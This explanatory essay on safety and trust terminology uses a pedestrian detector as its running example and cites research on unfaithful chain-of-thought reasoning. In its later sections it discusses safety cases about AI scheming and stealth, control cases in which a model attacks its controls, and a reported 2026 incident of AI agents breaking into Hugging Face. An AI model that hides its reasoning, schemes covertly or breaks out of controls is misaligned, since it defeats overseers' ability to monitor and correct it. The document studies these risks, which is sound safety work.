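The definitions disagree mainly about what bears the property. Interpretability can belong to a model or to an output, while explainability in TS 6254 and in aviation is a relation between a system and the people who receive the explanation. Imagining a different audience helps to show which concept a definition describes. If the team explained the detector to drivers instead of engineers, the network's structure would stay the same, but the detector's explainability in the sense of TS 6254 could change. A glossary entry for such a relation needs a field for the audience, just as "safe" needs one for conditions.

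### Faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what made the model produce its output. People can perfectly understand an unfaithful explanation, and the detector team could easily build one by accident.

Suppose nearly every pedestrian in the training images stood on a zebra crossing, and the network learned to report a pedestrian whenever it detected the stripes. A separate program captions each detection "reported because of a head, two legs and a walking posture". Of 1,000 test images, 480 show a person on a crossing, 480 show neither a person nor a crossing, 20 show a person elsewhere on the road, and 20 show an empty crossing. The caption's rule and the network's rule agree on the first two groups, so the caption predicts the network's output in 96% of the images. On a road without crossings, though, the network would miss every pedestrian, while the caption's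 rule would find them all.

The draft of TS 6254 defines *behavioural accuracy* as how well the outcomes to which an explanation leads match the system's actual decisions. The caption does very well by that measure. To find the problem, the engineers would have to separate the two possible causes, for example by painting out the stripes in the 480 images of people on crossings. The captions imply that the detector would still report all 480 people, but it would report none of them.

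The draft also has terms for this difference. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the system's decision, while a *justification* is information sufficient to choose the decision, with no assumption about what affected it. The caption is a justification. But ISO/IEC defines an explanation as the result of expressing either a rationale or a justification understandably, so in the draft's terms an unfaithful caption is still an explanation. A requirement that the detector "provide an explanation for each detection" wouldn't rule out such a caption.

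NIST deals with this more directly in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues. The first principle requires a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs, but sets no standard for their quality. The second requires that the intended audience can understand these explanations. The third, *explanation accuracy*, requires them to reflect correctly how the system reached its output. The fourth requires a system to work only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The caption satisfies the second principle but not the third, and a printout of every parameter in the network would do the reverse. Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy, since a detector can report a pedestrian correctly for a bad reason.

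Language models raise the same problem because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models questions with hints about the answer, selected the cases where a model had evidently used the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. These percentages are mainly of historical interest now that newer models have replaced both, but the method works for any model that shows its reasoning. As in the test with the painted-out stripes, the experimenters change a possible cause and compare the effect with the explanation.

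Faithfulness should have its own glossary entry, recorded as a property of the explanation. It should not be filed under explainability, because the ISO definitions don't clearly require it.

### Whether explanations help people judge a system

Even a faithful and understandable explanation may not help users decide how much to rely on an AI system, although ISO/IEC hopes that explainability can do this.

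*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how seeing a model's inner workings affects the people who use it. In the experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's workings and others saw only its predictions. Participants who saw the workings of a model with few inputs could better predict its output. But those who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as the model's price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause. The explanations were completely faithful, because participants were looking at the model itself.

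In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, participants read a language model's answer and explanation, then estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and with the correct answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

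Neither experiment involved drivers or cameras, so the size of the effects may not carry over to the detector. But they give the team good reason not to assume that users can judge it just because they understood it. The result with the reworded explanations is more encouraging, and suggests that a driver may gain more from being told honestly how uncertain the detector is than from being told how the network works.

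The team could run its own test, but it needs to choose the measure carefully. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers look at logged detections, of which 90% are correct. Without explanations, they accept 85% of the correct detections and 40% of the false ones. With heat maps, which colour the parts of the image that supposedly mattered most, they accept 95% and 90%. The share of detections they judge correctly rises from 82.5% to 86.5%, even though they have almost stopped distinguishing between correct and false detections, because accepting nearly everything works well when most detections are correct. The team should therefore report both acceptance rates. Whether accepting more detections means trusting the detector more is a separate question about people's attitudes.

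### Meanings of "transparency"

ISO/IEC keeps the definition of transparency from ISO/IEC 22989, under which appropriate information about a system "is communicated to relevant stakeholders". This definition treats transparency as disclosure and doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works.

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) lists what an organisation might disclose, with separate parts for the system's social and environmental context, the whole system, its models and its datasets. A company that builds on somebody else's general-purpose model can cite the model's existing documents and write its own for the complete system. If the detector team started from a purchased image model, it could reuse the supplier's description of the training procedure but would have to write its own list of recommended and precluded uses.

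The taxonomy doesn't treat more disclosure as always better, because source code may be proprietary and publishing data labellers' pay may invade their privacy. It also distinguishes a system's transparency from an organisation's, which concerns how the organisation communicates its activities and decisions. For example, a carmaker could disclose the detector's test results without saying who approved its release.

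The taxonomy's introduction describes transparency as stakeholders *receiving* relevant information, while a later clause describes the information as *made available* to them. If the team posts a report on an internal website and no safety engineer opens it, the detector is transparent under the later wording but not the earlier one.

Machine-learning researchers more often use "transparency" to mean insight into a model, the opposite of an opaque box. The two senses are independent. The team could document the detector thoroughly and still not know why it misses certain people, and a hobbyist could publish a simple, readable set of rules without any documentation.

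Articles 13 and 50 of the EU AI Act use "transparency" for different legal duties. Article 13 covers high-risk systems, for which the EU has postponed the obligations. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that cover each system's capabilities and limitations. Article 50 covers certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. Among other things, it requires providers to mark synthetic content and to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It probably doesn't apply to a car's pedestrian detector, but it could apply to the same car's voice assistant.

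| Sense of "transparency" | Who receives something? | Example from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Relevant stakeholders | A list of the cities where the team collected its training images |
| Insight into a model | Whoever examines the model | An analysis showing that the network relies on zebra stripes |
| Article 13 duty | Deployers | Instructions saying that the detector misses 10% of pedestrians in fog |
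| Article 50 duty | People who interact with a system or see its output | A notice that the voice assistant is an AI system |

"Disclosure" also has more than one meaning. ITI uses it for making users aware that they are dealing with an AI system, which is close to the duty in Article 50, whereas the ISO/IEC taxonomy uses it for information ranging from energy use to data provenance. The Act's right to an explanation is separate from the Article 50 duty. Under Article 86, people affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer about the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for the decision. An organisation could comply with Article 50 by displaying one sentence and still owe an affected person a detailed account under Article 86.

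Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum (2025), in *Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms*, criticize existing formal models of trustworthy AI for lacking explicit, unambiguous definitions of terms like "transparency". One ontology they discuss includes transparency but doesn't connect it to any definition in a law or standard. Another leaves out such characteristics because they are often poorly defined, and models activities, entities and agents instead.

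They propose a language that software can process. Developers would record each component of a system and the function it performs, such as detecting objects or ranking items. Each function would then link to aspects of trustworthiness through relations such as "supports", "negatively affects" and "possibly affects". In their example, a recommender system supports robustness by behaving consistently but may be biased towards items that are already popular. Including negative and uncertain relations is sensible, because positive links alone would show only the system's strengths.

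The proposal is a position paper, and Di Scala and colleagues leave the formal version and its testing to future work. They also don't define transparency, so a statement that a component "supports transparency" would be easy for software to process but as ambiguous as it is in English. Attaching the links to functions is also a problem, because a short list of rules and a large neural network can both detect objects, but only the rules show much about how the detection works.

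The detector team could still borrow the relations if it replaced "transparency" with the separate senses in the table and attached the links to particular components. A heat-map program would then have a "possibly affects" link to insight into the model and no link to disclosure. The team could change the "possibly affects" link to "supports" once a test like the one with the painted-out stripes showed that the heat maps were faithful.

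## Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Reviewers who see heat maps may accept more of the detector's reports without trusting it any more. Accepting a report is an action, while trust is an attitude, and neither shows whether the detector is trustworthy. The project's security engineers may call part of the vehicle's software "trusted" without referring to anyone's attitude. The shared glossary therefore needs separate entries for "trust", "trustworthy" and "trusted".

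### Trust and reliance

The definition of trust most useful to the team comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The situation matters because people need to trust a car's detector only when something depends on it, and nothing does while the car is parked.

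Lee and See describe a sequence in which people's beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. *Trust* is the attitude and *reliance* is the behaviour. A driver may have noticed that the detector found every pedestrian last month (a belief), feel comfortable with it (trust), decide to let it handle the next crossing (an intention) and keep a foot off the brake (reliance). Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See point out that operators sometimes trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they don't trust, as a delivery driver might if the employer forbids manual driving.

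Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead defined trust in 1995 as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. According to *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, this definition and the one of trust as an attitude come from the two papers that researchers cite most often when defining trust. The paper also connects the two definitions by describing how people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, which results in trust as an intention.

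A driver might think the detector works equally well on a quiet road and outside a school, but take over outside the school because a mistake there would be worse. The driver would give the same answer in both places to "How far do you trust the detector?" but different answers to "Would you let it handle this crossing?" A team that mixed the two kinds of question could conclude that drivers think the detector works badly near schools, when only the stakes had changed.

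NIST's online glossary of security terms, which collects definitions from its publications, has an even wider range of meanings for "trust". One is a belief that an entity meets certain expectations, another is a characteristic of the entity, and a third is a capability for keeping untrustworthy people off a network. The phrase "the NIST definition of trust" is therefore ambiguous.

### When trust and trustworthiness don't match

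Whether the driver trusts the detector and whether it is good enough are separate questions, so there are four cases.

| | The detector is good enough for the conditions | The detector isn't good enough |
|---|---|---|
| The driver trusts it | Justified trust: the driver lets the car brake in clear weather | Overtrust: the driver lets the car brake in fog |
| The driver doesn't trust it | Distrust: the driver switches the system off in clear weather | Justified caution: the driver takes over in fog |

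Overtrust can lead to *misuse*, Lee and See's term for relying on automation inappropriately. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to *disuse*, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined their benefits.

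Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what the automation can do. In everyday English, a driver who rightly doubts an unreliable detector also distrusts it. If the team borrows the term, it should note Lee and See's narrower sense. Otherwise, a report of "widespread distrust among drivers" could mean either that drivers trust the automation too little or that they are right to doubt it.

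Trust and trustworthiness come in degrees, so the four cases are a simplification. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability *calibration*. They use *resolution* for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of capability. In the invented tests described earlier, the detector missed 3% of pedestrians in clear images and 10% in fog. A driver who rates their trust at 8 out of 10 in clear weather and 7.8 in fog has poor resolution, because the miss rate more than triples while the rating barely changes. "Increase drivers' trust" is therefore a bad requirement. A better one is that drivers rely on the system in clear weather and take over in fog.

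The table's column headings also hide a judgement. Prince, Marcinkiewicz and Watson complain that writers on trust confuse what people measure about a system with what they conclude about it. A miss rate of 3% is a measurement. To conclude that the detector is good enough, somebody has to choose a limit, and the glossary should show who chose it.

### "Trusted" parts of a system

Security engineers call a component *trusted* if its failure can break the security policy, which states what the system must protect. The vehicle's program for checking signatures on software updates is trusted because an attacker who gets past it can install anything. It would still be trusted if every engineer on the project thought it was badly written. A *trustworthy* component is one that won't fail. An employee who holds the company's signing key and sells it is trusted but not trustworthy.

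In the 1980s, US government criteria for evaluating secure computers defined the *trusted computing base* as all the mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. Engineers generally try to keep this set small, because a flaw in any part of it can compromise the system's security. A company that advertises "trusted AI" means it as praise, but a security engineer could reasonably read it as a warning that the system's security depends on the AI.

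Some security engineers have called a component "trustworthy" when there is evidence that it won't fail. A perfect component that nobody has tested isn't trustworthy in this sense, though it would be if the word meant only that the component won't fail.

### Accounts of trustworthiness

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the joint committee JTC 1 that engineers usually cite as TS 5723, also includes evidence in its definition. It defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to its notes, different characteristics matter in different settings, and the term can also apply to data and organisations. The notes list 15 example characteristics, from accountability to usability. Two cars with identical software could therefore differ in trustworthiness if only one manufacturer kept its test records. This makes sense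 to a buyer, who can't inspect the software and must rely on the records.

ISO/IEC took most of the vocabulary's definitions from other standards and corrected some of them. It changed "any" to "a variety of" circumstances in the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of robustness, and redefined safety as a property of the system instead of an "expectation". Someone who copies these entries from the original standards will therefore get different concepts.

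Policy documents tend to list what trustworthy AI consists of. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of 65 terms compiled by experts from both sides, includes two such lists. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The European Commission's expert group lists three components, saying that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust.

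These accounts also differ in content. Fairness is on NIST's list but not among ISO/IEC's 15 examples, although those are only examples. Only the European account makes lawfulness a separate component, so under it a car could stop being trustworthy when it enters a country with stricter rules. The expert group also wants AI to be robust from a "social perspective", which none of the robustness definitions the team has collected so far covers. NIST's own lists vary too, as a definition of trustworthiness in its security glossary lists privacy, reliability, resilience, safety and security, but not fairness or explainability.

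A list is easier to check than a general definition, but it doesn't specify how much of each characteristic is enough. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) try to specify this in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*. They adopt ISO/IEC's definition and turn it into eight dimensions, including capability, safety, fairness and human oversight. Evaluators convert each test result to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) and report the dimensions separately, so that high capability can't offset poor safety in an average. Some failures override the usual scoring. For example, an agent whose rate of unsafe actions is 20% or more gets 0 for safety.

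The framework excludes robotics and real-time control, so the detector team can't use it directly. It also shows how easily a definition can mention stakeholders without their expectations affecting the evaluation. Evaluators can add tests for a particular use, but the eight dimensions and the scoring thresholds are the same for everyone. A system could therefore score well even if nobody had asked the people it affects what they expect. Many of them would presumably object long before one in five of its actions was unsafe.

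### Low expectations and conflicting expectations

Suppose a company tells buyers that its detector finds 60% of pedestrians in daylight. The buyers expect 60%, and independent tests confirm that figure. Although the detector misses two in every five pedestrians, it seems trustworthy under ISO/IEC's definition because it verifiably meets the buyers' expectations.

A parking sensor that beeps near walls but misses thin poles can be trustworthy if the manufacturer states this limit on the box, because the buyer knows what to expect and pays for any scratched paint. A car's pedestrian detector is different because the people it misses didn't buy it. If "stakeholders" includes everyone a system can affect, it includes pedestrians, who expect cars to stop for them.

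Widening the group doesn't solve the whole problem, because the people affected may also expect very little. "Expect" can refer to a prediction ("I expect the bus to be late") or a demand ("I expect you to be on time"). If ISO/IEC's definition refers to predictions, a company could make its detector more trustworthy by warning everyone how bad it is. If it refers to demands, residents of a street with dangerous traffic can still demand safe cars, even if they have given up hope of getting them. Lee and See quote a writer who makes a related distinction between expecting somebody to perform a role competently and expecting them to put other people's interests first.

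The second reading is better, but it needs a standard for deciding which demands are reasonable. For injuries, the team can use the tolerable level of risk from ISO/IEC's Guide 51. Another definition in NIST's glossary describes a trustworthy thing as worthy of being trusted to fulfil "whatever critical requirements may be needed". This avoids part of the difficulty, because what a crossing needs from a detector doesn't fall when people get used to bad ones.

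Disagreement between stakeholders is harder to deal with. Suppose the team can choose between two settings for the vehicle. At the cautious setting, it fails to stop for 2 pedestrians in every 10,000 encounters and brakes needlessly 5 times in every 1,000 kilometres. At the other setting, the figures are 10 and 1. A pedestrians' group will accept at most 3 failures, and drivers who travel behind the vehicle will accept at most 2 needless stops, so each setting satisfies only one group. Neither setting is trustworthy if the vehicle has to satisfy both groups, but both are if satisfying one is enough. ISO/IEC's definition contains no rule for combining expectations, so it doesn't determine which requirement applies.

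A better detector might satisfy both groups, but other conflicts have no technical solution. For example, accident investigators may expect the vehicle to keep identifiable video of everyone nearby, while passers-by expect it to keep none.

The definition works best as a template for stating to whom something is trustworthy, for what, above what minimum, and on what evidence. "The vehicle is trustworthy" then becomes "The vehicle meets the pedestrian group's limit of 3 failures in 10,000 encounters, as shown by these trials". The longer statement makes it clear that drivers behind the vehicle are not included, though it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

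### What "assurance" names

"Assurance" has at least as many meanings as "trust". Some refer to grounds for confidence and others to activities. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, a standard on systems and software assurance, uses the term to mean grounds for justified confidence in a claim. In aviation, it means the planned and systematic actions that provide such confidence. The UK government's guidance on AI assurance uses it to mean measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Zhao describes AI assurance similarly and lists testing, auditing, certification and argument among its methods.

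In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song and colleagues define assurance as the process of determining whether a system "performs as intended". This includes *verification*, checking whether the system was built right, and *validation*, checking whether it was the right system to build. They say assurance also requires appropriate design and implementation, so under this definition it covers most of engineering.

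DeepMind's safety team used "assurance" differently in a 2018 post that divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. The team used it to mean monitoring AI systems and enforcing limits on what they do, with tools such as off-switches. Security engineers use it to mean how much people can rely on a protective mechanism.

| Source or field | What "assurance" refers to | Category |
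|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 | Grounds for justified confidence in a claim | Result |
| Aviation | Planned actions that provide confidence | Activity |
| UK government | Measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness | Activity |
| Song and colleagues | Determining whether a system performs as intended | Activity |
| DeepMind, 2018 | Monitoring systems and enforcing limits | Technical mechanism |
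| Security engineering | How much reliance a mechanism can bear | Amount |

If the team writes "We have assurance for the detector in fog," a manager can't tell which kind of assurance it has. Suppose the team has run every planned test and found that the detector misses 10% of pedestrians, when the requirement allows 5%. Assurance as an activity is complete, but assurance as a result is missing, because the team has no grounds for confidence that the detector meets its requirement. The vehicle may still have a monitor that detects fog and hands control to the driver, which would be assurance in DeepMind's sense.

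The categories are connected because activities and mechanisms can produce the grounds for confidence. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, survey techniques ranging from formal methods, which search a system's possible states for dangerous ones, to monitors that run while the system operates. They note that the results of all these techniques can serve as evidence in a safety argument.

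DeepMind's "assurance" is also close to what Song and colleagues call "control", which means monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. Matching the two AI safety documents by term would therefore pair the wrong entries. The team could avoid this by writing "assurance activities", "grounds for confidence" or "runtime monitor", and using "assurance" alone only in quotations.

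### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Engineers use an *assurance case* to present their grounds for confidence in a system. A *safety case* is an assurance case that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby published in 2021, divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. Its users also search for *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim may fail.

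The detector team could begin with the figures from its invented tests:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In clear weather, the vehicle fails to stop safely in at most 5 of every 100,000 encounters with a pedestrian |
| Evidence | The detector misses 3% of pedestrians in clear images; in trials, the backup brake failed after 1 miss in 1,000 |
| Argument | 3% × 1/1,000 is 3 in 100,000, which is below the limit |
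| Side-claim | On real roads, the backup works as often after a miss as it did in the trials |
| Defeater | The trials included nobody who stepped out from behind a parked van, where camera and radar may both detect a person too late |

The defeater here is a reason to doubt the side-claim, which states what must be true for the argument to work. Suppose one miss in ten involves someone behind a van, and the backup fails in 5% of those cases. The failure rate is then 0.03 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05), or about 18 in 100,000, more than three times the limit. The team can improve the backup, limit the claim to streets without parked vans, or gather evidence that such cases are much rarer.

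*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to examine a case of this kind. The positive view is a check that the claims follow from the evidence, and the negative view is a search for defeaters. The third view covers residual doubt, the uncertainty that remains after the other two. An open defeater may only show where the team needs more evidence, so it doesn't necessarily mean the case will fail.

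The method also uses the term *substitution* for a step in which an argument replaces one thing with another, which somebody has to justify. This step often goes unnoticed when people use one term for two concepts. The detector team substitutes labelled images for people on real roads. Barrett and colleagues found a more doubtful substitution in a Google DeepMind safety case, which treated stealth in humans as equivalent to stealth in AI systems on the premise that AI systems resemble humans in the relevant ways. They judged this premise unvalidated and recorded defeaters against it. Because the word "stealth" is used for both, only the explicit substitution shows that the argument needs the two concepts to match.

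Barrett and colleagues' main concern is that a company can have a safety case that nobody there understands, especially if the decision is rushed or an AI system wrote the documents. They propose that the decision-maker also produce a statement of what they do and don't understand. Where the decision-maker relies on an expert, the statement must give grounds for trusting the expert's understanding, which Barrett and colleagues call *warranted deference*. In the terms used above, this is trust with a written record of the trustee's trustworthiness. The researchers have designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet given them to anyone.

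### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

The detector team's case is about a vehicle in clear weather, and the detector is only one part of that vehicle. Zhao uses this kind of difference to distinguish "safe AI", a property of a model or component, from the "safe use of AI", which also depends on the users, the organisation, the operating conditions and the rest of the system. Following Bloomfield and Rushby, Zhao recommends assuring the safe use of AI. This means adding monitors, independent guards and simpler parts that are easier to justify around a learned component that is hard to explain, rather than putting all trust in that component. In security engineering terms, the learned component is then less "trusted".

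A claim that an AI system is safe in a particular setting can easily be mistaken for a claim that the system itself is safe. The Google DeepMind case was an argument that the company's model lacked the ability to cause severe harm through *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers don't share. Barrett and colleagues found that the argument assumed oversight like that inside Google and covered only use within the company. A customer gets the model without that oversight, so the claim no longer holds. In their view, the case looked like an *inability* case, which is based on what the model can't do, but was a *control* case, which is based on what people would prevent it from doing.

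Barrett and colleagues take their remedy from other industries. Under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, a supplier can develop a part without knowing which vehicle will use it, as long as the supplier states its assumptions about that use. They want AI developers to do the same by supplying models with safety cases that list the conditions customers must meet.

Safe use depends on controls that a very capable system might get past. Barrett and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and they know of no safety case based on AI alignment that would cover every use of a model. Developers and their customers therefore have to rely on control cases, which must account for the possibility that the model attacks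 the controls. Zhao's recommendation is easier to follow for a pedestrian detector, which can't plan.

### Checking a safety case for undefined terms

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which wants an AI coding agent to write some of the software for robots that work alongside people. Four team members with different backgrounds worked on the trial for 12 weeks, supported by a leader and by Bloomfield, who had developed the method. The trial was therefore a demonstration by people close to the method rather than an independent test.

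One part of the method checks *ontological coherence*. Reviewers ask whether the case defines its terms and uses them consistently, and whether any term has a specialised meaning in one of the fields involved, such as safety or security.

The check produced one clear improvement, a definition of the harm in question. The Google DeepMind case used "severe harm" without defining it, and an earlier review, also led by Barrett, had assumed a loss of more than $1 billion. For RobotCorp, the team replaced the phrase with "unacceptable harm", meaning a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. This definition includes a robot killing one worker, which the $1 billion threshold might not have. The main claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is less than 1 in 10,000.

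Even with numerical thresholds, the new definition is ambiguous because it doesn't define "casualty". If the term covers any injury, two workers bruising their fingers would count as unacceptable harm, but one worker losing a hand would not unless the company loses more than $10 million. The definition also counts harm over the robots' whole lifetime, while the claim covers three months. If the agent introduces a flaw in the second month that injures people five years later, it is unclear whether the claim covers those injuries.

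The lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure is another gap, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open defeater. If the probability were exactly 1 in 10,000 in every three-month period, the chance of unacceptable harm over ten years would be about 1 in 250, which a reader reassured by the three-month figure might not accept.

Definitions also determine whether the probabilities in a case cover all the risk. RobotCorp's case allows a probability of 1 in 20,000 for harm from human malice, 1 in 40,000 for harm from the agent's mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for harm from its scheming, for a total of 1 in 10,000. This total is a reliable upper limit only if every way of causing harm falls under at least one of these headings. The case defines scheming as intentional and covert, so engineers who find a dangerous flaw in the agent's code have to decide whether it was deliberate before they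 know which allowance it counts against.

Two terms taken from the Google DeepMind case, "stealth" and "basic situational awareness", remain poorly defined. Basic situational awareness is roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including how people oversee it. The case divides this into three components, but doesn't show that they are complete or how much of each counts as "basic". Evaluators could therefore design or interpret their tests to reach the conclusion they want. Barrett and colleagues record this problem as a defeater and plan to delete that part of the argument from the next version.

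They check terminology only briefly, and they think software would be the best way to do a full check, since the case draws on fields from AI evaluation to human factors. The detector team can begin without software by underlining every term in its main claim and applying the comparison form to each. "Stop safely" is a good first term because its meaning can differ between fields. If the vehicle stops in time for the pedestrian but the car behind runs into it, the safety engineers will call that a failure, while a script that measures only the distance to the pedestrian will record a success.

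## Choosing and recording the relation between two concepts

Once the detector team has compared two definitions, someone has to record how the concepts are related. The word "related" alone conveys little, because the machine-learning engineers' 'false negative' is related to both the safety engineers' 'missed detection' and late braking, but in quite different ways. A more specific relation is a stronger claim and takes more work to check.

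### Four styles of relation

Scarfone and colleagues describe four "relationship styles", ready-made sets of relations for different purposes. A team can use several on the same pair of documents.

| Style | What it records | Example from the detector project | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Two items are related | The entry for 'recall' points to the hazard analysis | Pointing readers to more information, or making a first draft |
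| Supportive | One item helps to achieve another | Rejecting unfamiliar images supports the requirement not to brake needlessly | Tests, controls and requirements |
| Set theory | How far two items overlap | 'Ghost detection' is a subset of 'detection error' | Two similar lists, such as two editions of a standard |
| Structural | One item sits under another | 'Detector' sits under 'braking system' | Copying the hierarchy that a document already has |

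A crosswalk takes the least work to make. The other styles can be turned into crosswalks by deleting the relation types, but turning a crosswalk into one of them means examining every pair again. A crosswalk can still be a sensible start when people want to agree on which pairs matter before they argue about how the pairs are related.

The supportive style has three optional labels. Radar is an "example of" a way to locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, because a pair of cameras might also do it. Detecting a pedestrian is "integral to" stopping for them, because the vehicle can't stop for a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Labelling the test images "precedes" measuring recall, because it has to happen first but isn't part of the measurement.

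None of the four styles can express the answer to the team's first competency question, which asks what hazards a false negative can lead to. A false negative can lead to late braking, but it doesn't help achieve late braking and isn't a kind of late braking. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in that their styles can't link a technology's components to known threats. They allow custom relations but warn that each new one makes mappings harder to combine and gives mappers another subtle choice. For the detector, one extra relation called "can lead to", with a written definition, is probably enough.

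### Set relations and their rationales

The set-theory style has five relations: subset of, superset of, equal, intersects with, and no relationship. Each needs a *rationale*, which states whether the mapper compared the wording of the two items (*syntactic*), their meaning (*semantic*), or the results of carrying them out (*functional*).

The relation between two concepts can depend on the rationale for comparing them. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework have nearly identical entries on issuing and checking identities, but one has "users" where the other has "individuals", and the last few words are in a different order. Under a syntactic rationale, which compares wording, the entries only intersect. NIST's published mapping uses a semantic rationale and records the relation as equal, which is right if "users" and "individuals" mean the same thing in their respective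 documents. For another pair, the mapping uses a functional rationale. Managing and protecting physical access to all assets is a superset of managing physical access to data and devices, because doing the first also accomplishes the second.

"Subset" is also ambiguous about what the sets contain. Suppose one requirement is to stop for pedestrians in clear weather, and a second, stricter one is to stop for them in clear weather and fog. The first is a subset of the second if the sets contain demands, but the second is a subset of the first if they contain the vehicles that comply, because every vehicle that meets the second requirement also meets the first.

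Scarfone and colleagues define a subset by content, so one requirement is a subset of another if the other includes all its demands. Their table for converting set relations into supportive ones changes "subset of" to "supports (integral to)". This works for the two requirements, since no vehicle can meet the stricter one without meeting the easier one. The conversion fails for kinds of things. Every ghost detection is a detection error, but a detector can make errors without any ghost detections, so ghost detections aren't integral to detection errors. The team should write down what its sets contain and shouldn't convert relations between kinds automatically.

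"Intersects with" has no supportive equivalent in the table, because it records that two concepts overlap but not how. This is one reason Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style for lists in which few pairs merely intersect. Unfortunately, the terms that cause the detector team the most trouble mostly belong to such pairs.

### SKOS matches and OWL equivalence

Software needs relations with fixed names and known consequences. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines five for linking concepts in different vocabularies.

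| SKOS relation | What it means | Machine-learning glossary | Safety glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactMatch | People can very probably use either concept across a wide range of searches | 'Ego vehicle', the car that carries the detector | 'Subject vehicle' |
| closeMatch | People can use either concept in some searches | 'Pedestrian', anyone with a labelled box | 'Pedestrian', anyone who might step into the road |
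| broadMatch | The second concept is broader | 'Cyclist' | 'Vulnerable road user' |
| narrowMatch | The second concept is narrower | 'Detection error' | 'Ghost detection' |
| relatedMatch | The concepts are associated, but neither is broader | 'False negative' | 'Late braking' |

The direction of broadMatch is easy to get wrong. "Cyclist broadMatch vulnerable road user" means that "vulnerable road user" is the broader concept. It can be read as "cyclist has the broader match vulnerable road user". SKOS also treats a broad match as an ordinary "broader" link, so once a program loads both glossaries and the mapping, "cyclist" sits under "vulnerable road user" as if both entries came from the same glossary.

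W3C's definitions are loose about when to use each relation. Mapping Commons, a community project, gives stricter advice in its guide *How to pick the right mapping predicates*, whose examples come mostly from biology. The guide advises against closeMatch in most cases, because nearly any two similar concepts are close in some sense. It reserves broad and narrow matches for concepts of the same category, and related matches for direct counterparts in different categories, such as an apple and an apple tree. It also recommends asking whether a match is fit for its purpose rather than whether it is correct. For example, the detector team's two senses of "pedestrian" match for some purposes but not for others.

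OWL, the language for formal ontologies, has stricter relations. Its equivalentClass relation means that two classes have exactly the same members, so any statement about every member of one also applies to every member of the other. Its sameAs relation means that two names refer to a single thing. W3C warns against using either for SKOS concepts. Linking 'love' in one vocabulary to 'adoration' in another with sameAs, for example, gives each concept both preferred labels, which breaks the SKOS rule of one preferred label per language. Mapping Commons considers OWL probably excessive unless the team knows it has to reason over the merged vocabularies.

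### Why exact matches chain and close matches don't

Exact match is a *transitive* relation, which means that if A is an exact match for B, and B for C, software may conclude that A is an exact match for C. W3C didn't make closeMatch transitive, to avoid what it calls "compound errors".

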